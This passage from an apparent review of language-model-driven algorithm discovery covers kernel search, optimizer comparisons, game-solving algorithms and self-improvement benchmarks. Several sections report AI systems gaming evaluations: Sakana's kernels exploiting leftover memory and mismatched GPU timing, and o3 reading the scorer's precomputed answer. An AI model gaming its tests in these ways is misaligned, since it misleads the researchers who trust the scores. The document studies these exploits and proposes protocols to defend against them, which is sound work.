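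*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then acknowledged its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In some cases, this let kernels avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a user who had examined some of the kernels with discovering the exploit.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one such exploit. The evaluator runs the reference code, which leaves the correct answer in memory. If the evaluator then reads the candidate's output from that memory, a kernel that does nothing appears to return the right answer almost instantly. In another exploit, the kernel does its work in one GPU queue while the timer measures a different one.

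Later in 2025, Sakana's researchers tested a revised system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing problems. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports flaws in 88 of the tasks. Without those tasks, the average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

Two of the flawed tasks show what went wrong:

- One task averages the results of a calculation into a single number and applies softmax, a function that rescales a list of numbers to add up to 1. With only one number in the list, the answer is always 1. A kernel that simply wrote 1 ran 124 times as fast as the original.
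- Another multiplies a matrix by one that has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. The original code did not use the shortcut of scaling each row by one number, and a kernel that did was 51 times as fast. The kernel's answer was correct, but its speedup came mainly from a poor baseline.

Most of the 88 tasks had wasteful baselines like the second one. In other tasks, the output hardly changed with the input or was always close to zero, so a kernel that returned only zeros could pass a loose check.

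On a sturdier benchmark with varied inputs, the system still produced kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. The gains were smaller for the backward pass, which calculates gradients. Lange and colleagues also had language models look for incorrect kernels before the hardware test. These checkers were right 73 to 82% of the time, accurate enough to save GPU time but not to replace the test.

Hardware limits can also expose false speedups. An H100 GPU needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format, so any faster reported time must be wrong. Training loss has no equally clear limit, because nobody knows exactly how predictable text is.

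Closing one loophole does not close the others. In one test described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. Instead, it wrote a program that searched the running code for the answer the scoring system had already calculated and returned that answer.

### Gains that depend on a weak baseline

A correct score can still mislead if the baseline has poor settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined a training recipe that many optimizer papers had used for comparison. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Several of those papers had claimed a twofold speedup for their new optimizers.

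The best settings also change with the amount of data. Patel and Patel trained the winner of their second search on the full dataset and compared it with the standard method. The result depended on how they had chosen the settings.

| Program | How the researchers chose the settings | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | tuned on a small sample | 0.4349 |
| Found program | tuned on a small sample | 0.4490 |
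| Standard method | tuned on the full dataset | 0.4544 |
| Found program, simplified | taken from the row above | 0.4619 |

When both methods used settings tuned on a small sample, the discovered program beat the standard method by 0.0141. Retuning only the standard method on the full dataset put it ahead by 0.0054. Once the discovered program had comparable settings, it led by 0.0075. The two methods had comparable settings only in the first and last comparisons, and the first overstates the gain by almost a factor of two.

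### Gains that shrink as models grow

Wen and colleagues then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of four sizes, tuning each optimizer separately. They measured each optimizer's speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount that optimizer needed. If AdamW needed 14 billion tokens and another optimizer needed 10 billion, the speedup was 1.4.

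The fastest optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, treat each layer's gradient as a matrix. Muon, for example, evens out the strength of the update across different directions in that matrix, while AdamW rescales each number separately. The advantage of these optimizers fell as the models grew:

| Parameters | Highest speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|
| 130 million | 1.4 times |
| 300 to 520 million | about 1.3 times |
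| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 times |

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon still reached a lower loss than AdamW, but its models no longer scored higher on benchmarks, averaging 66.98% to AdamW's 67.15%. Optimizers like Muon can also add up to about 10% to the computation in each step, which would cancel most of a 1.1-fold saving in data. A trend fitted to the results predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

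The comparison included Lion, the optimizer found in the search that tested 30,000 functions. It performed about as well as AdamW while using less memory, but it fell further behind as the models grew.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW as models grew from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedup lasted only when the researchers adjusted the settings correctly for each size.

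A simplified layer shows why the settings have to change. Suppose a layer has 512 inputs, all equal to 1, and one step of AdamW raises every weight by 0.001, so the layer's output rises by 0.512. With 4,096 inputs, the same step raises the output by about 4.1, so the learning rate should fall to an eighth to keep the change the same. Muon limits the overall size of a layer's update, so its learning rate for a square layer should stay constant as the layer widens. When Qiu and colleagues gave Muon the scaling rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1.

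Small errors in the settings matter because a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in computation. Qiu and colleagues estimate that lowering the loss by 2% can match the gain from about 40% more computation.

Poorly scaled settings may therefore explain some of the decline that Wen and colleagues found. They predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. Qiu and colleagues varied the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimizers on larger models and found no better values, which makes their result more convincing on this point. However, they trained each model on only 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues used up to eight times as many. The two studies also used different data and batch sizes, and neither tested models with more than 1.4 billion parameters. Moonshot AI trained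 Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using a version of Muon. This shows that the method is practical at that size, but not how much faster it is than AdamW.

### Why a search on small models can pick the wrong method

Suppose method A makes training 1.1 times as fast at every model size, while method B makes it 1.3 times as fast at 100 million parameters and no faster at a billion. A search that tests only the smaller model keeps B and discards A. When a search tests hundreds of candidates, the winner is likely to have scored well partly through luck and partly because it suits the size of the test model. Repeating the test with new random seeds can expose the luck, but checking whether the gain depends on size requires runs at other sizes.

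A candidate whose main idea is sound can still fail on a larger model because of its constants. When a language model adjusts a learning rate over many turns, it finds a good value for one width, and the code then uses that value at every other width. A candidate that calculates its learning rate from the width is more likely to work on a larger model.

Short tests create a similar bias. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training. The best optimizer at the end also depended on the amount of data. Muon performed best with up to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times.

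Some gains do carry over. The changes that Karpathy's agent found for nanochat also improved a somewhat larger model. In *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), Karpathy proposes that large laboratories let many agents tune small models, then try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He acknowledges that this is much more complex at scale than with his own training code, which was only 630 lines long.

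### A test protocol

Each of these steps guards against one of the failures above:

1. Measure the noise before searching. Train the seed program several times, and check that one good change made by hand clearly beats the variation between runs. Otherwise the search will mostly select luck.
2. Keep the evaluator where the candidate cannot read or change it, and vary the test inputs. This prevents candidates from copying answers, skipping checks or misleading the timer. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) also recommends limiting which code the language model can edit, because rewrites of whole files led to more frequent and subtler cheating. Someone should still read the winning code.
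3. Tune the baseline and the winner with the same number of trials, and do so again when the amount of data changes. This prevents a better learning rate from passing as a better method.
4. Train both methods again with fresh seeds. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, showing a difference of d at two standard errors takes about 8(s/d)² runs of each method. A difference as large as s takes eight runs, and one half as large takes 32.
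5. Test the winner on tasks that played no part in the search or in the choice of finalists. This reveals methods that fit only the search tasks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses held-back tasks in this way to study thousands of attempts at code optimization. Researchers should use these tasks only once, because choosing another winner after seeing the results turns them into search tasks.
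6. Repeat the comparison on at least two larger models, with settings adjusted for each size, and train to the end. Two larger sizes can show whether the gain is shrinking, which a single one may not.

The larger models account for most of the cost. In the earlier example, 200 candidates at $60 each cost $12,000. Eight new runs of the winner and eight of the baseline would add $960. A model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, needs about nine times the computation, so one run of each method would cost $1,080 in total. With ten times the size and ten times the data, the two runs would cost $12,000, as much as the whole search.

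## Can people understand the methods the search finds?

People can usually read a discovered program and, with enough tests, work out which parts it needs. It is much harder to tell which solutions the program will favour when many fit the training data. The best-studied example is a game-solving algorithm from Google DeepMind. The researchers named it after a mechanism that mattered very little on new games in their own later tests.

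### Reading a rule and predicting its results

Someone who reads a program can follow what each line computes without knowing which lines affect the result. Researchers test this with ablations, in which they remove one part, run the method again and compare the scores. Even then, they may not know the method's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach certain solutions among all those that fit the data.

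Suppose a model multiplies each of four inputs by a separate parameter and adds the results. Its one training example has inputs of 3, 1, 1 and 1 and a target of 12. Gradient descent and sign descent, which uses only the sign of each slope, both start from zero and take small steps.

| Method | Parameters it reaches | Prediction on the training example | Prediction if the first input drops to 0 |
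|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Sign descent | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 6 |

Of all the parameters that fit the example, gradient descent finds those with the smallest sum of squares (12, compared with 16 for sign descent), while sign descent finds those with the smallest maximum value (2, compared with 3 for gradient descent). Each rule takes one line of code, but neither property appears in the code, so a reader has to derive it. For a rule with ten interacting parts, the derivation may be too difficult.

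### Solving a game by adding up regrets

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. The algorithms look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Exploitability measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium as the amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply, averaged over the players.

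Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) is the standard approach. The algorithm plays against itself for many iterations. At each decision point, it calculates a regret for every action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy did. It adds up these regrets over the iterations and plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative totals. If raising has a total of 6, calling 2 and folding −4, the next strategy raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies approaches an equilibrium, even if the strategy keeps changing from one iteration to the next.

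Old regrets can slow this down. An action with a total of −100 that has become good, and now gains 1 per iteration, needs about 100 iterations before the algorithm tries it again. CFR+, a well-known variant, avoids this by resetting negative totals to zero. Another variant, discounted CFR (DCFR), shrinks them at iteration t by multiplying them by

t^β / (t^β + 1)

and does the same to positive totals with a different exponent, α. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) gives the settings that DCFR's inventors recommended in 2019: α = 1.5, β = 0, and an average that weights each iteration by t². With β = 0, negative totals halve at every iteration.

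The DeepMind search started from CFR+. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could rewrite how the algorithm adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages the strategies. Each candidate's score was its exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four small games. The evaluator calculated exploitability exactly and the algorithms use no randomness, so the scores did not depend on luck in training, unlike DiscoPOP's.

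### What the winning code contains

The search produced Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR (VAD-CFR). Across 18 games, including the four used in the search, VAD-CFR had lower exploitability than every human-designed baseline on 15 and ranked in the top three on the rest.

The code is ordinary Python with comments, but its overall behaviour is hard to see from the individual lines. For example, three factors set how much one iteration's strategy counts in the average, and all three depend on m, the largest regret at that decision point:

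- t raised to a power that grows from 2 to at most 3.5 as m increases;
- a "stability factor", 1/(1 + m^1.5), which gives less weight to iterations with large regrets;
- a factor that the comments mark as new, √(1 + m/2), which gives more weight to the same iterations.

The last two factors partly cancel each other, and the first has a larger effect than both. At iteration 1,000, a regret of 1 multiplies the first factor by 178, halves the second and raises the third by 22%, so the strategy counts about 109 times as much as one with no regret. A reader would expect from the name "stability factor" that calmer iterations should count for more.

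The volatility in the algorithm's name is a running average of recent regrets. The code appears to keep one average for the whole game instead of one for each decision point. If so, the average mostly reflects the last ten or so decision points the program visited, and the result depends on the order of the visits.

VAD-CFR also contains constants in units of the game's payoffs. It assumes regrets rarely exceed 2 and keeps every total from falling below −20. Counting winnings in cents instead of dollars would multiply every regret by 100 and change how VAD-CFR plays, although the game would be the same. Plain CFR and CFR+ would play as before, because they use only the ratios between regrets.

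Edits that add code can survive in such a search as long as they don't lower the score. One in five prompts asked the language model to simplify the program, but that was evidently not enough to keep it simple.

### Which parts it needs

Li and colleagues removed parts of VAD-CFR one at a time and tested each version on the four training games and 14 others. They measured the change in exploitability in powers of ten and averaged the middle half of the games to limit the influence of extreme results. The table converts their figures into ordinary multiples, so a number above 1 means that removing the part made exploitability worse.

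| Change to VAD-CFR | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Start averaging at once, without a 500-iteration delay | 180,000 | 101 |
| Stop shrinking negative totals quickly | 15,600 | 11.6 |
| Stop predicting the next regrets | 10.7 million | 8.0 |
| Remove a 10% boost to positive regrets | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Remove the volatility adjustment | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| Keep only the delay, the shrinking and the prediction | 6.3 | 0.76 |

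The last row is a distilled algorithm that the researchers call WOP-CFR (warm-started optimistic predictive CFR). In their units, it scored −0.802 on the training games, meaning its exploitability was about six times as high, and +0.119 on the test games, meaning its exploitability was 24% lower. It has no constants in units of payoff, which may be one reason it does better on new games.

The volatility adjustment barely matters on the test games. An earlier abstract of *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* had listed it first among the "novel, non-intuitive mechanisms" that let VAD-CFR outperform its rivals. Testing did support the other two mechanisms on that list, prediction and the delay. The code was readable all along, but it took testing each part separately to show that this plausible explanation was partly wrong.

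WOP-CFR's loss on the training games is probably less serious than it looks. The small stakes in these games limit how high exploitability can go, so removing prediction can make it ten million times as high only if it started close to zero. A sixfold difference between two exploitabilities that close to zero would make no practical difference to play. The average also covers only two games, because it uses the middle half of the results from four.

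WOP-CFR's gain on the test games may be overstated, because the researchers chose which parts to keep after seeing the ablation results on those same games. Eleven of the 14 test games also belong to the same families as the training games (poker, Liar's Dice and a bidding game called Goofspiel). WOP-CFR beats the human-designed baselines on 14 games, while VAD-CFR beats them on 15. A fairer conclusion is that the simple WOP-CFR does about as well as the complicated VAD-CFR, which is still a useful result.

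The table also shows that removing one part at a time can mislead, because the parts depend on each other. Removing the boost or the volatility adjustment alone made the test results worse, but removing both, along with several other parts, made them better. The researchers also did not test every part separately; the ablation table has no row for the conflicting weights or the floor of −20.

### How new are the parts that matter?

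WOP-CFR discounts negative totals somewhat faster than human-tuned DCFR. It uses β = −0.1 where DCFR uses 0, so at iteration 500 it keeps 35% of a negative total, while DCFR keeps 50%. The action with a total of −100 would recover in four iterations instead of six. Li and colleagues overstate this difference when they describe the treatment as an extreme form of discounting that forgets much faster than DCFR. CFR+, the seed program, discards negative totals completely, so the search moved towards keeping more of them.

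The ablation cannot show that −0.1 is better than 0, because it compared −0.1 with 1.5, at which the algorithm forgets almost nothing. It confirms that forgetting bad totals helps, which DCFR's inventors already knew. WOP-CFR's α of 1.5 and its weights of t² also match the settings they chose. Its prediction step resembles that of predictive CFR+, an earlier human-designed variant, which also predicts that the next regrets will be like the last ones.

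The 500-iteration delay has the largest effect on the test games, and it is half of the test's 1,000 iterations. The published prompt doesn't mention 1,000 iterations, so the 500 probably came from selection by score. All the published results for the CFR variants use the same 1,000-iteration horizon, so it is unclear whether the delay is a general principle or a setting that suits the test.

A simple calculation suggests that the 500-iteration delay is specific to this horizon. With weights of t², the first 500 iterations would make up 12.5% of the average after 1,000 iterations, enough for poor early play to spoil a nearly perfect strategy. After 10,000 iterations they would make up only 0.0125%, so skipping them would matter much less. After 400 iterations, WOP-CFR would have no average strategy. Delaying averaging until halfway through the planned run might work at every length, but that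 would be a different algorithm and would need to be tested separately.

The results also come from a single search. In a September 2026 follow-up, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues ran several independent searches for ways to plan ahead in games. The searches found different formulas, which generally did well against 15 established methods. A part can therefore be essential to one program and absent from another that works as well, so an ablation of one winning program is weak evidence of what every good algorithm needs.

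The follow-up also builds part of the analysis into the search. A game-playing program needs a general planning method and some knowledge of the particular game, and good knowledge can hide poor planning. The evaluator therefore scores each new planning method against a standard one that uses the same knowledge. The system also limits how complex the code can be.

### A bias in the simpler program

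The DeepMind team also used AlphaEvolve on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which solves a game by building up a population of strategies. In each round, PSRO plays all the strategies against each other, chooses a mixture of them, computes the best reply to that mixture and adds the reply to the population. The search changed how PSRO chooses the mixture, both for training and for the final evaluation.

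The result, SHOR-PSRO, combines a form of regret matching, a pull towards the single best strategy, and several settings that change over time. Removing the regret matching made exploitability 19 times as high on the test games. Removing the pull or freezing the settings improved the test results slightly.

In one ablation, the researchers used the training mixture for the final evaluation, and exploitability fell on the training games too, by 40%. The separate evaluation code was therefore a mistake, since deleting it would have improved the score the search was optimizing.

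The distilled version, PM-PSRO (projection matching), had 13% lower exploitability than SHOR-PSRO on the test games. It subtracts the population's unweighted average payoff from each strategy's payoff, sums the differences over time, and plays the strategies with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Ordinary regret matching instead subtracts the current mixture's payoff. SHOR-PSRO's code also subtracts the unweighted average, although the procedure is labeled regret matching in the comments.

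The difference introduces a bias. Suppose that against a fixed opponent, three strategies earn 10, 9 and −100. Their average is −27, so the totals change by 37, 36 and −73 per step. PM-PSRO plays the best strategy 51% of the time and the second best 49%, however long it runs. Ordinary regret matching compares the second strategy's 9 with the mixture's 9.5, so that strategy's total falls until it drops out. Without the third strategy, the average would be 9.5 and PM-PSRO would play only the best one.

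Li and colleagues write that subtracting the average gives the solver "geometric immunity to extreme payoff outliers", but in this example a single extreme payoff changes the solution completely. They could not have found this through their ablations, because every version they tested subtracts the plain average.

The bias may even be useful, because a more varied mixture of opponents could lead to more robust replies. In tests on thousands of random games with three to five players, both SHOR-PSRO and PM-PSRO reached lower exploitability than the human-designed methods. But PM-PSRO may not find the exact equilibrium of a fixed set of strategies.

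### Lion's hidden limit

The optimizer Lion shows how long it can take to work out a method's bias. Google found it in 2023 with a program search that used no language model, and its discoverers simplified it by hand before publishing it. Lion moves every parameter by the same amount, in a direction given by the sign of a mix of current and past gradients. It also applies weight decay, which pulls each parameter w towards zero with strength λ. Each step therefore changes w by

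learning rate × (±1 − λw)

If w reaches 1/λ, the pull towards zero equals the largest possible push away from it, so w can grow no further. With λ = 0.4, no parameter can stay above 2.5. In the four-input example, Lion could then reach sign descent's solution (2, 2, 2, 2) but not gradient descent's (3, 1, 1, 1).

The limit can be derived in a line of algebra, but showing what Lion does within it took longer. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) recounts a 2024 analysis which found that Lion minimizes the loss subject to the condition that no parameter exceeds 1/λ in size. Weight decay usually just pulls parameters gently toward zero, but in Lion it strictly limits their size.

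The boundary doesn't affect every run. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that parameters stay below three quarters of the limit if they start below half of it and the run lasts at most 1/(2 × learning rate × λ) steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 1, that is 5,000 steps. In longer runs, parameters can come closer to the boundary, so the same code can favour different solutions in a short test and a full training run.

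The analysis of Lion later helped researchers understand Muon, an optimizer that people designed. Lion does not necessarily reduce the loss at every moment, so the proof tracks a different quantity that does always fall. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) adapts this proof to Muon, where the limit applies to how far a whole matrix of parameters can stretch its input instead of to each parameter separately. Researchers were already training models with Muon when this analysis appeared, so explanations can also come late for methods that people design.

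### When the rule is a neural network

The update rule in Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, is a neural network, so there is much less that people can read. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), the released version, Disco103, matches or beats human-designed rules on Atari games and two other sets of game-like tasks.

Researchers can still study such a rule from the outside, by giving it experience and observing how it changes an agent. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) did this with a forerunner of DiscoRL. The search determined what agents should predict, with no requirement that they estimate future reward as a critic does. The paper reports that the rule developed its own alternative to such estimates and a form of bootstrapping. A rule trained only on toy problems also worked reasonably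 well on Atari games, so what it had learned was not limited to those problems.

Ablations are harder on a neural network than on code because the network has no separate lines for prediction that researchers could delete. They can block an input, but the network never learned to work without it, so a fair comparison may require training a new rule. *GREMLIN* (2026) puts the training of one DiscoRL rule, Disco57, at about 34 billion steps of experience across 57 games. *GREMLIN* applies the same procedure to smaller agents and simpler environments with about 225 million steps, a scale at which more groups could train several rules and compare them.

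### Losses that avoid certainty

For classification losses, a group has worked out one effect on the trained model in some detail. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning*, analysed losses from two evolutionary searches that used no language model. One of these losses, called Baikal, averages the following over all classes:

−log h + y/h

Here h is the probability the network assigns to a class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term is large when the network assigns the correct class a low probability. The first term also applies to the wrong classes, so the loss grows without limit as their probabilities approach zero.

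The loss is therefore lowest before the network becomes certain. With two classes, the minimum is at a probability of 71% for the correct one. With n equally likely alternatives in the formula, it is at 1/√n. For ten classes, that is 32% for the correct class and 7.6% for each of the others. The correct class still has the highest probability, so accuracy can be excellent.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen prove that training with the Baikal loss does not settle where the error is zero. Standard cross-entropy, by contrast, always pushes the correct answer's probability up. They argue that Baikal's behavior acts as regularization, because a network that is never certain is less likely to memorize its training examples.

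The other search, TaylorGLO, tuned the coefficients of a polynomial loss. One of its losses for image classification pushes down the probability of every class. At the start of training, the strength of this push is about 387 for wrong classes and 386 for the correct one. Probabilities must add up to 1, so only the difference matters, and the correct class's probability rises. At a perfect fit, the strength is 374 for wrong classes and 515 for the correct one, so the correct class's probability falls. The researchers saw this reversal in a training run, where the loss mostly pulled examples towards the right answer early on and pushed more of them away later.

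They also turned the analysis into a check that improves the search. A loss must favour the correct class at the start, and a simple condition on the coefficients rejects losses that don't, before any training. Such checks can be too strict. A similar condition for preference losses would have rejected DiscoPOP because its slope at zero has the wrong sign, even though it works about as well as DPO.

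### Does analysis keep up with use?

Because language models write their discoveries as code, people can read them and find the missing factor of β that causes DiscoPOP's hump, the reversed sign in one of RLDiscover's programs, and the plain average in PM-PSRO. They can then correct or simplify the program, which is much harder with a rule like Disco103.

How well people can learn which parts of a program matter depends at least as much on the evaluator as on the program. VAD-CFR was easy to analyze partly because its code was readable. Its scores were also exact, so one run per game was enough to test each ablation. DiscoPOP's code is far shorter, but random variation in training makes such comparisons noisy, and nobody has shown whether the hump in its loss function helps.

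People adopt training methods before anyone has fully explained them, as they did with Lion and Muon, so the lack of a full explanation is a weak argument against using a discovered method. But automated search makes the backlog of unexplained methods worse, because it can produce hundreds of working candidates in the time it takes a person to analyse one.

The least-studied question is whether a discovered loss affects honesty, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) or safety. Neither Lu and colleagues' tests of DiscoPOP nor Xu and colleagues' tests of their replacements for GRPO cover these effects, though others may have tested for them. The nearest result is from Gonzalez and Miikkulainen, who evolved losses that made image classifiers more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool the network. That robustness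 was one of the goals of their search rather than a side effect they discovered afterwards.

Baikal shows why accuracy scores cannot reveal whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a ten-class network reached the minimum of that loss on every image, it could be right 99% of the time while giving its answers a probability of only 32%. A search that rewards accuracy would keep the loss without detecting this mismatch. A direct test of DiscoPOP would be to train several models with it and several with DPO, match them on chat quality, and compare how often each is right when it expresses high confidence.

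## How far can the search go, and can its gains feed back into it?

Language models have mostly found training methods by recombining techniques people had already published, and most searches use small models because testing on larger ones takes too much compute. In principle, a better method could produce a better model, which could then find still better methods. The gains published so far are too small to drive such a loop alone. But by November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI help of all kinds had sped up model development at Anthropic, perhaps twofold.

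### Do language models leave known methods behind?

Even the reinforcement-learning search that excluded the standard mechanisms produced planning algorithms made of familiar parts. The models' training data may partly explain this, but an older search, which used no language model, suggests that it is not the only reason.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for learning algorithms starting from empty programs. Each program had three functions: one set up the memory, one made predictions, and one learned from each training example. Random mutations added, removed or changed instructions, using 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. These operations did not include derivatives or anything specific to machine learning.

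Even on simple linear data, only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard method. Evolution did better because it could build on partial successes.

In one experiment, the training data came from small neural networks with random parameters. With only one network to imitate, evolution produced code that contained that network's parameters. This no longer worked with 100 different networks, and evolution instead produced a learning function that performs backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the slope of the loss for every parameter by working backwards through the layers. The researchers had made the search easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs.

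They then lifted most of the restrictions and searched on small images. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on a two-class test, compared with 82.22% for a tuned two-layer network. It added noise to its inputs, multiplied inputs together, rescaled gradients to a fixed length, and made its predictions with the sum of the parameters from all training steps. Researchers had already published versions of all these techniques.

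The evolutionary search had no access to published papers, so a discovered method that resembles published work isn't necessarily a copy. Some techniques may be the easiest good solutions to reach. Real and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their design still contained human bias. For instance, programs processed one example at a time, so the search could not discover techniques that work on batches.

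The search could start from nothing because its tests were tiny. Each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second. At that speed, 10,000 processes running for five days would test at least 8 trillion candidates, while the Stanford pre-training search tested 800 ideas per language model. Searches that train real language models can't test enough candidates to start from nothing, which pushes them towards methods that already work.

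The design of most language-model searches also rules out some kinds of novelty. DiscoPOP, the RLDiscover programs and the replacements for GRPO all rely on backpropagation. In searches like these, the candidate supplies a loss and fixed code calculates the gradient, so the language model could not replace backpropagation.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A search on small models overestimates methods whose gains shrink as models grow and underestimates methods whose gains increase. Suppose a method makes no difference at 100 million parameters but makes training 1.3 times as fast at 10 billion. A search on the small model discards it, so it isn't among the finalists retested on larger models.

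To find it directly, researchers would have to test candidates on models with 10 billion parameters. With 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data, each test would take 10,000 times the computation. The $60 test in the earlier example would cost $600,000, and testing 200 candidates would cost $120 million.

Testing each candidate at several small model sizes and looking for a rising trend takes less computation. If the gain in this example grew steadily with each doubling of the model, it would be about 4% at 200 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues estimated that a 2% lower loss is equivalent to about 40% more computation, so a 4% gain would lower the loss by about 0.2%. Random variation in a single training run could easily hide a difference that small.

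Cheaper hardware helps, and Real and colleagues expected experiments that were large at the time to become small by later standards. But the largest models keep growing too, so a broad search at their size may remain unaffordable. A better language model could produce fewer bad candidates, or perhaps predict from theory which ideas will scale. Checking its choices would still require at least one large run.

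### Can agents redesign a training algorithm?

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well current agents improve training algorithms that researchers use. They took ten research codebases, each with a different type of algorithm, such as supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization or pruning (removing parameters from a trained model). An agent had four hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU to read and change the code and try ideas on a quick test. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours, and an evaluator that the agent never saw scored the resulting model. The original code got the same hardware and time.

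The tasks use different measures, so the researchers convert every result to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing useful scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. The average over 290 attempts by all six systems was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, and its best setting reached 0.288. The 0.16 in the headline of Sina's *最强AI改进自己仅得0.16分?* (2026) ("Does the strongest AI score only 0.16 at improving itself?") is the average for all six systems, not the strongest system's score.

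On average, then, the agents did better than the original algorithms, but they did worse in 124 of the 290 attempts. The table gives the best of 29 results for six of the tasks.

| Task | Original algorithm | Best submission | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, coding problems solved | 12.7% | 13.8% | 0.111 |
| Averaging of finished models, image accuracy | 68.6% | 70.1% | 0.143 |
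| Preference optimization, instructions followed | 42.4% | 62.2% | 0.409 |
| Pruning, perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.420 |
| Reinforcement learning for images, aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.714 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning, puzzles solved | 17.0% | 100% | 1.000 |

The averages are low partly because of the scoring scale. On the pruning task, a score of 1 requires a perplexity of 1, or predicting every token of a text with certainty. No language model can do that, and cutting perplexity by three quarters scores only 0.420. The benchmark also has no human scores for comparison, so it is unclear whether 0.250 is a good result for four hours' work.

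The multi-turn task has a large influence on the averages. Several agents solved every puzzle in it, and without it the overall average falls to 0.147. Each configuration was run only once on each task, so comparisons between settings are noisy. Opus 5 scored 0.288 at medium reasoning effort and 0.190 at a much higher level, mainly because the higher-effort run missed the solution to the multi-turn task.

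Chi and colleagues distinguish three ways to improve training. Systems engineering makes the same calculation run faster, data work changes what the model learns from, and algorithm design changes how it learns. They argue that self-improvement must come mostly from algorithm design, because hardware limits the gains from systems engineering and the supply of good text limits the gains from data work.

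To see what the agents had tried, the researchers had a language model classify each submission's changes. Of the 263 submissions with classifiable changes, 141 altered only how the run went, such as its length, learning rate or choice of checkpoint. The other 122 changed the loss, the update rule, the training signal or the data. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. The second group combines data changes with new algorithms, although the argument for the benchmark separates them.

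Stronger systems were also more likely to attempt such changes, so the gap doesn't show how much the changes themselves helped. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level increased the share of submissions with such changes from 8% to 64% and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

The most successful submissions relied on known techniques. In the puzzle task, agents replaced GRPO with imitation learning. They generated puzzles, calculated the best move at each step, and trained the model to copy it. In the pruning task, an agent added distillation, training the smaller model to reproduce the original's outputs. These were good engineering decisions that worked far better than adjusting GRPO would have. But the imitation approach needs a program that can already solve the puzzles, so it isn't a general replacement for reinforcement learning.

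### The feedback argument, step by step

If language models can improve training methods, the improvement could speed up later improvements. The argument for a self-reinforcing loop needs four claims to hold:

1. The search finds methods that are better than the ones in use.
2. Training with those methods produces a language model that is better at research.
3. That model finds further improvements more easily than its predecessor did.
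4. The extra help is large enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

The first claim is well supported for kernels and lightly tuned training recipes, but much less so for code that experts have already tuned.

Most discovered methods don't feed back into the search because they don't improve the kind of model that runs it. DiscoPOP trains a chatbot to write preferred answers, and the reinforcement-learning programs control simulated bodies. One exception is the kernel heuristic found by Google's AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini. The heuristic shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Better pre-training recipes and replacements for GRPO could have a larger effect if they work on the largest models.

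An improvement can also be too narrow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI systems might become much better at optimizing research benchmarks without improving at other valuable work. The systems might also improve at only some types of algorithmic change, and the remaining types would then limit the feedback loop.

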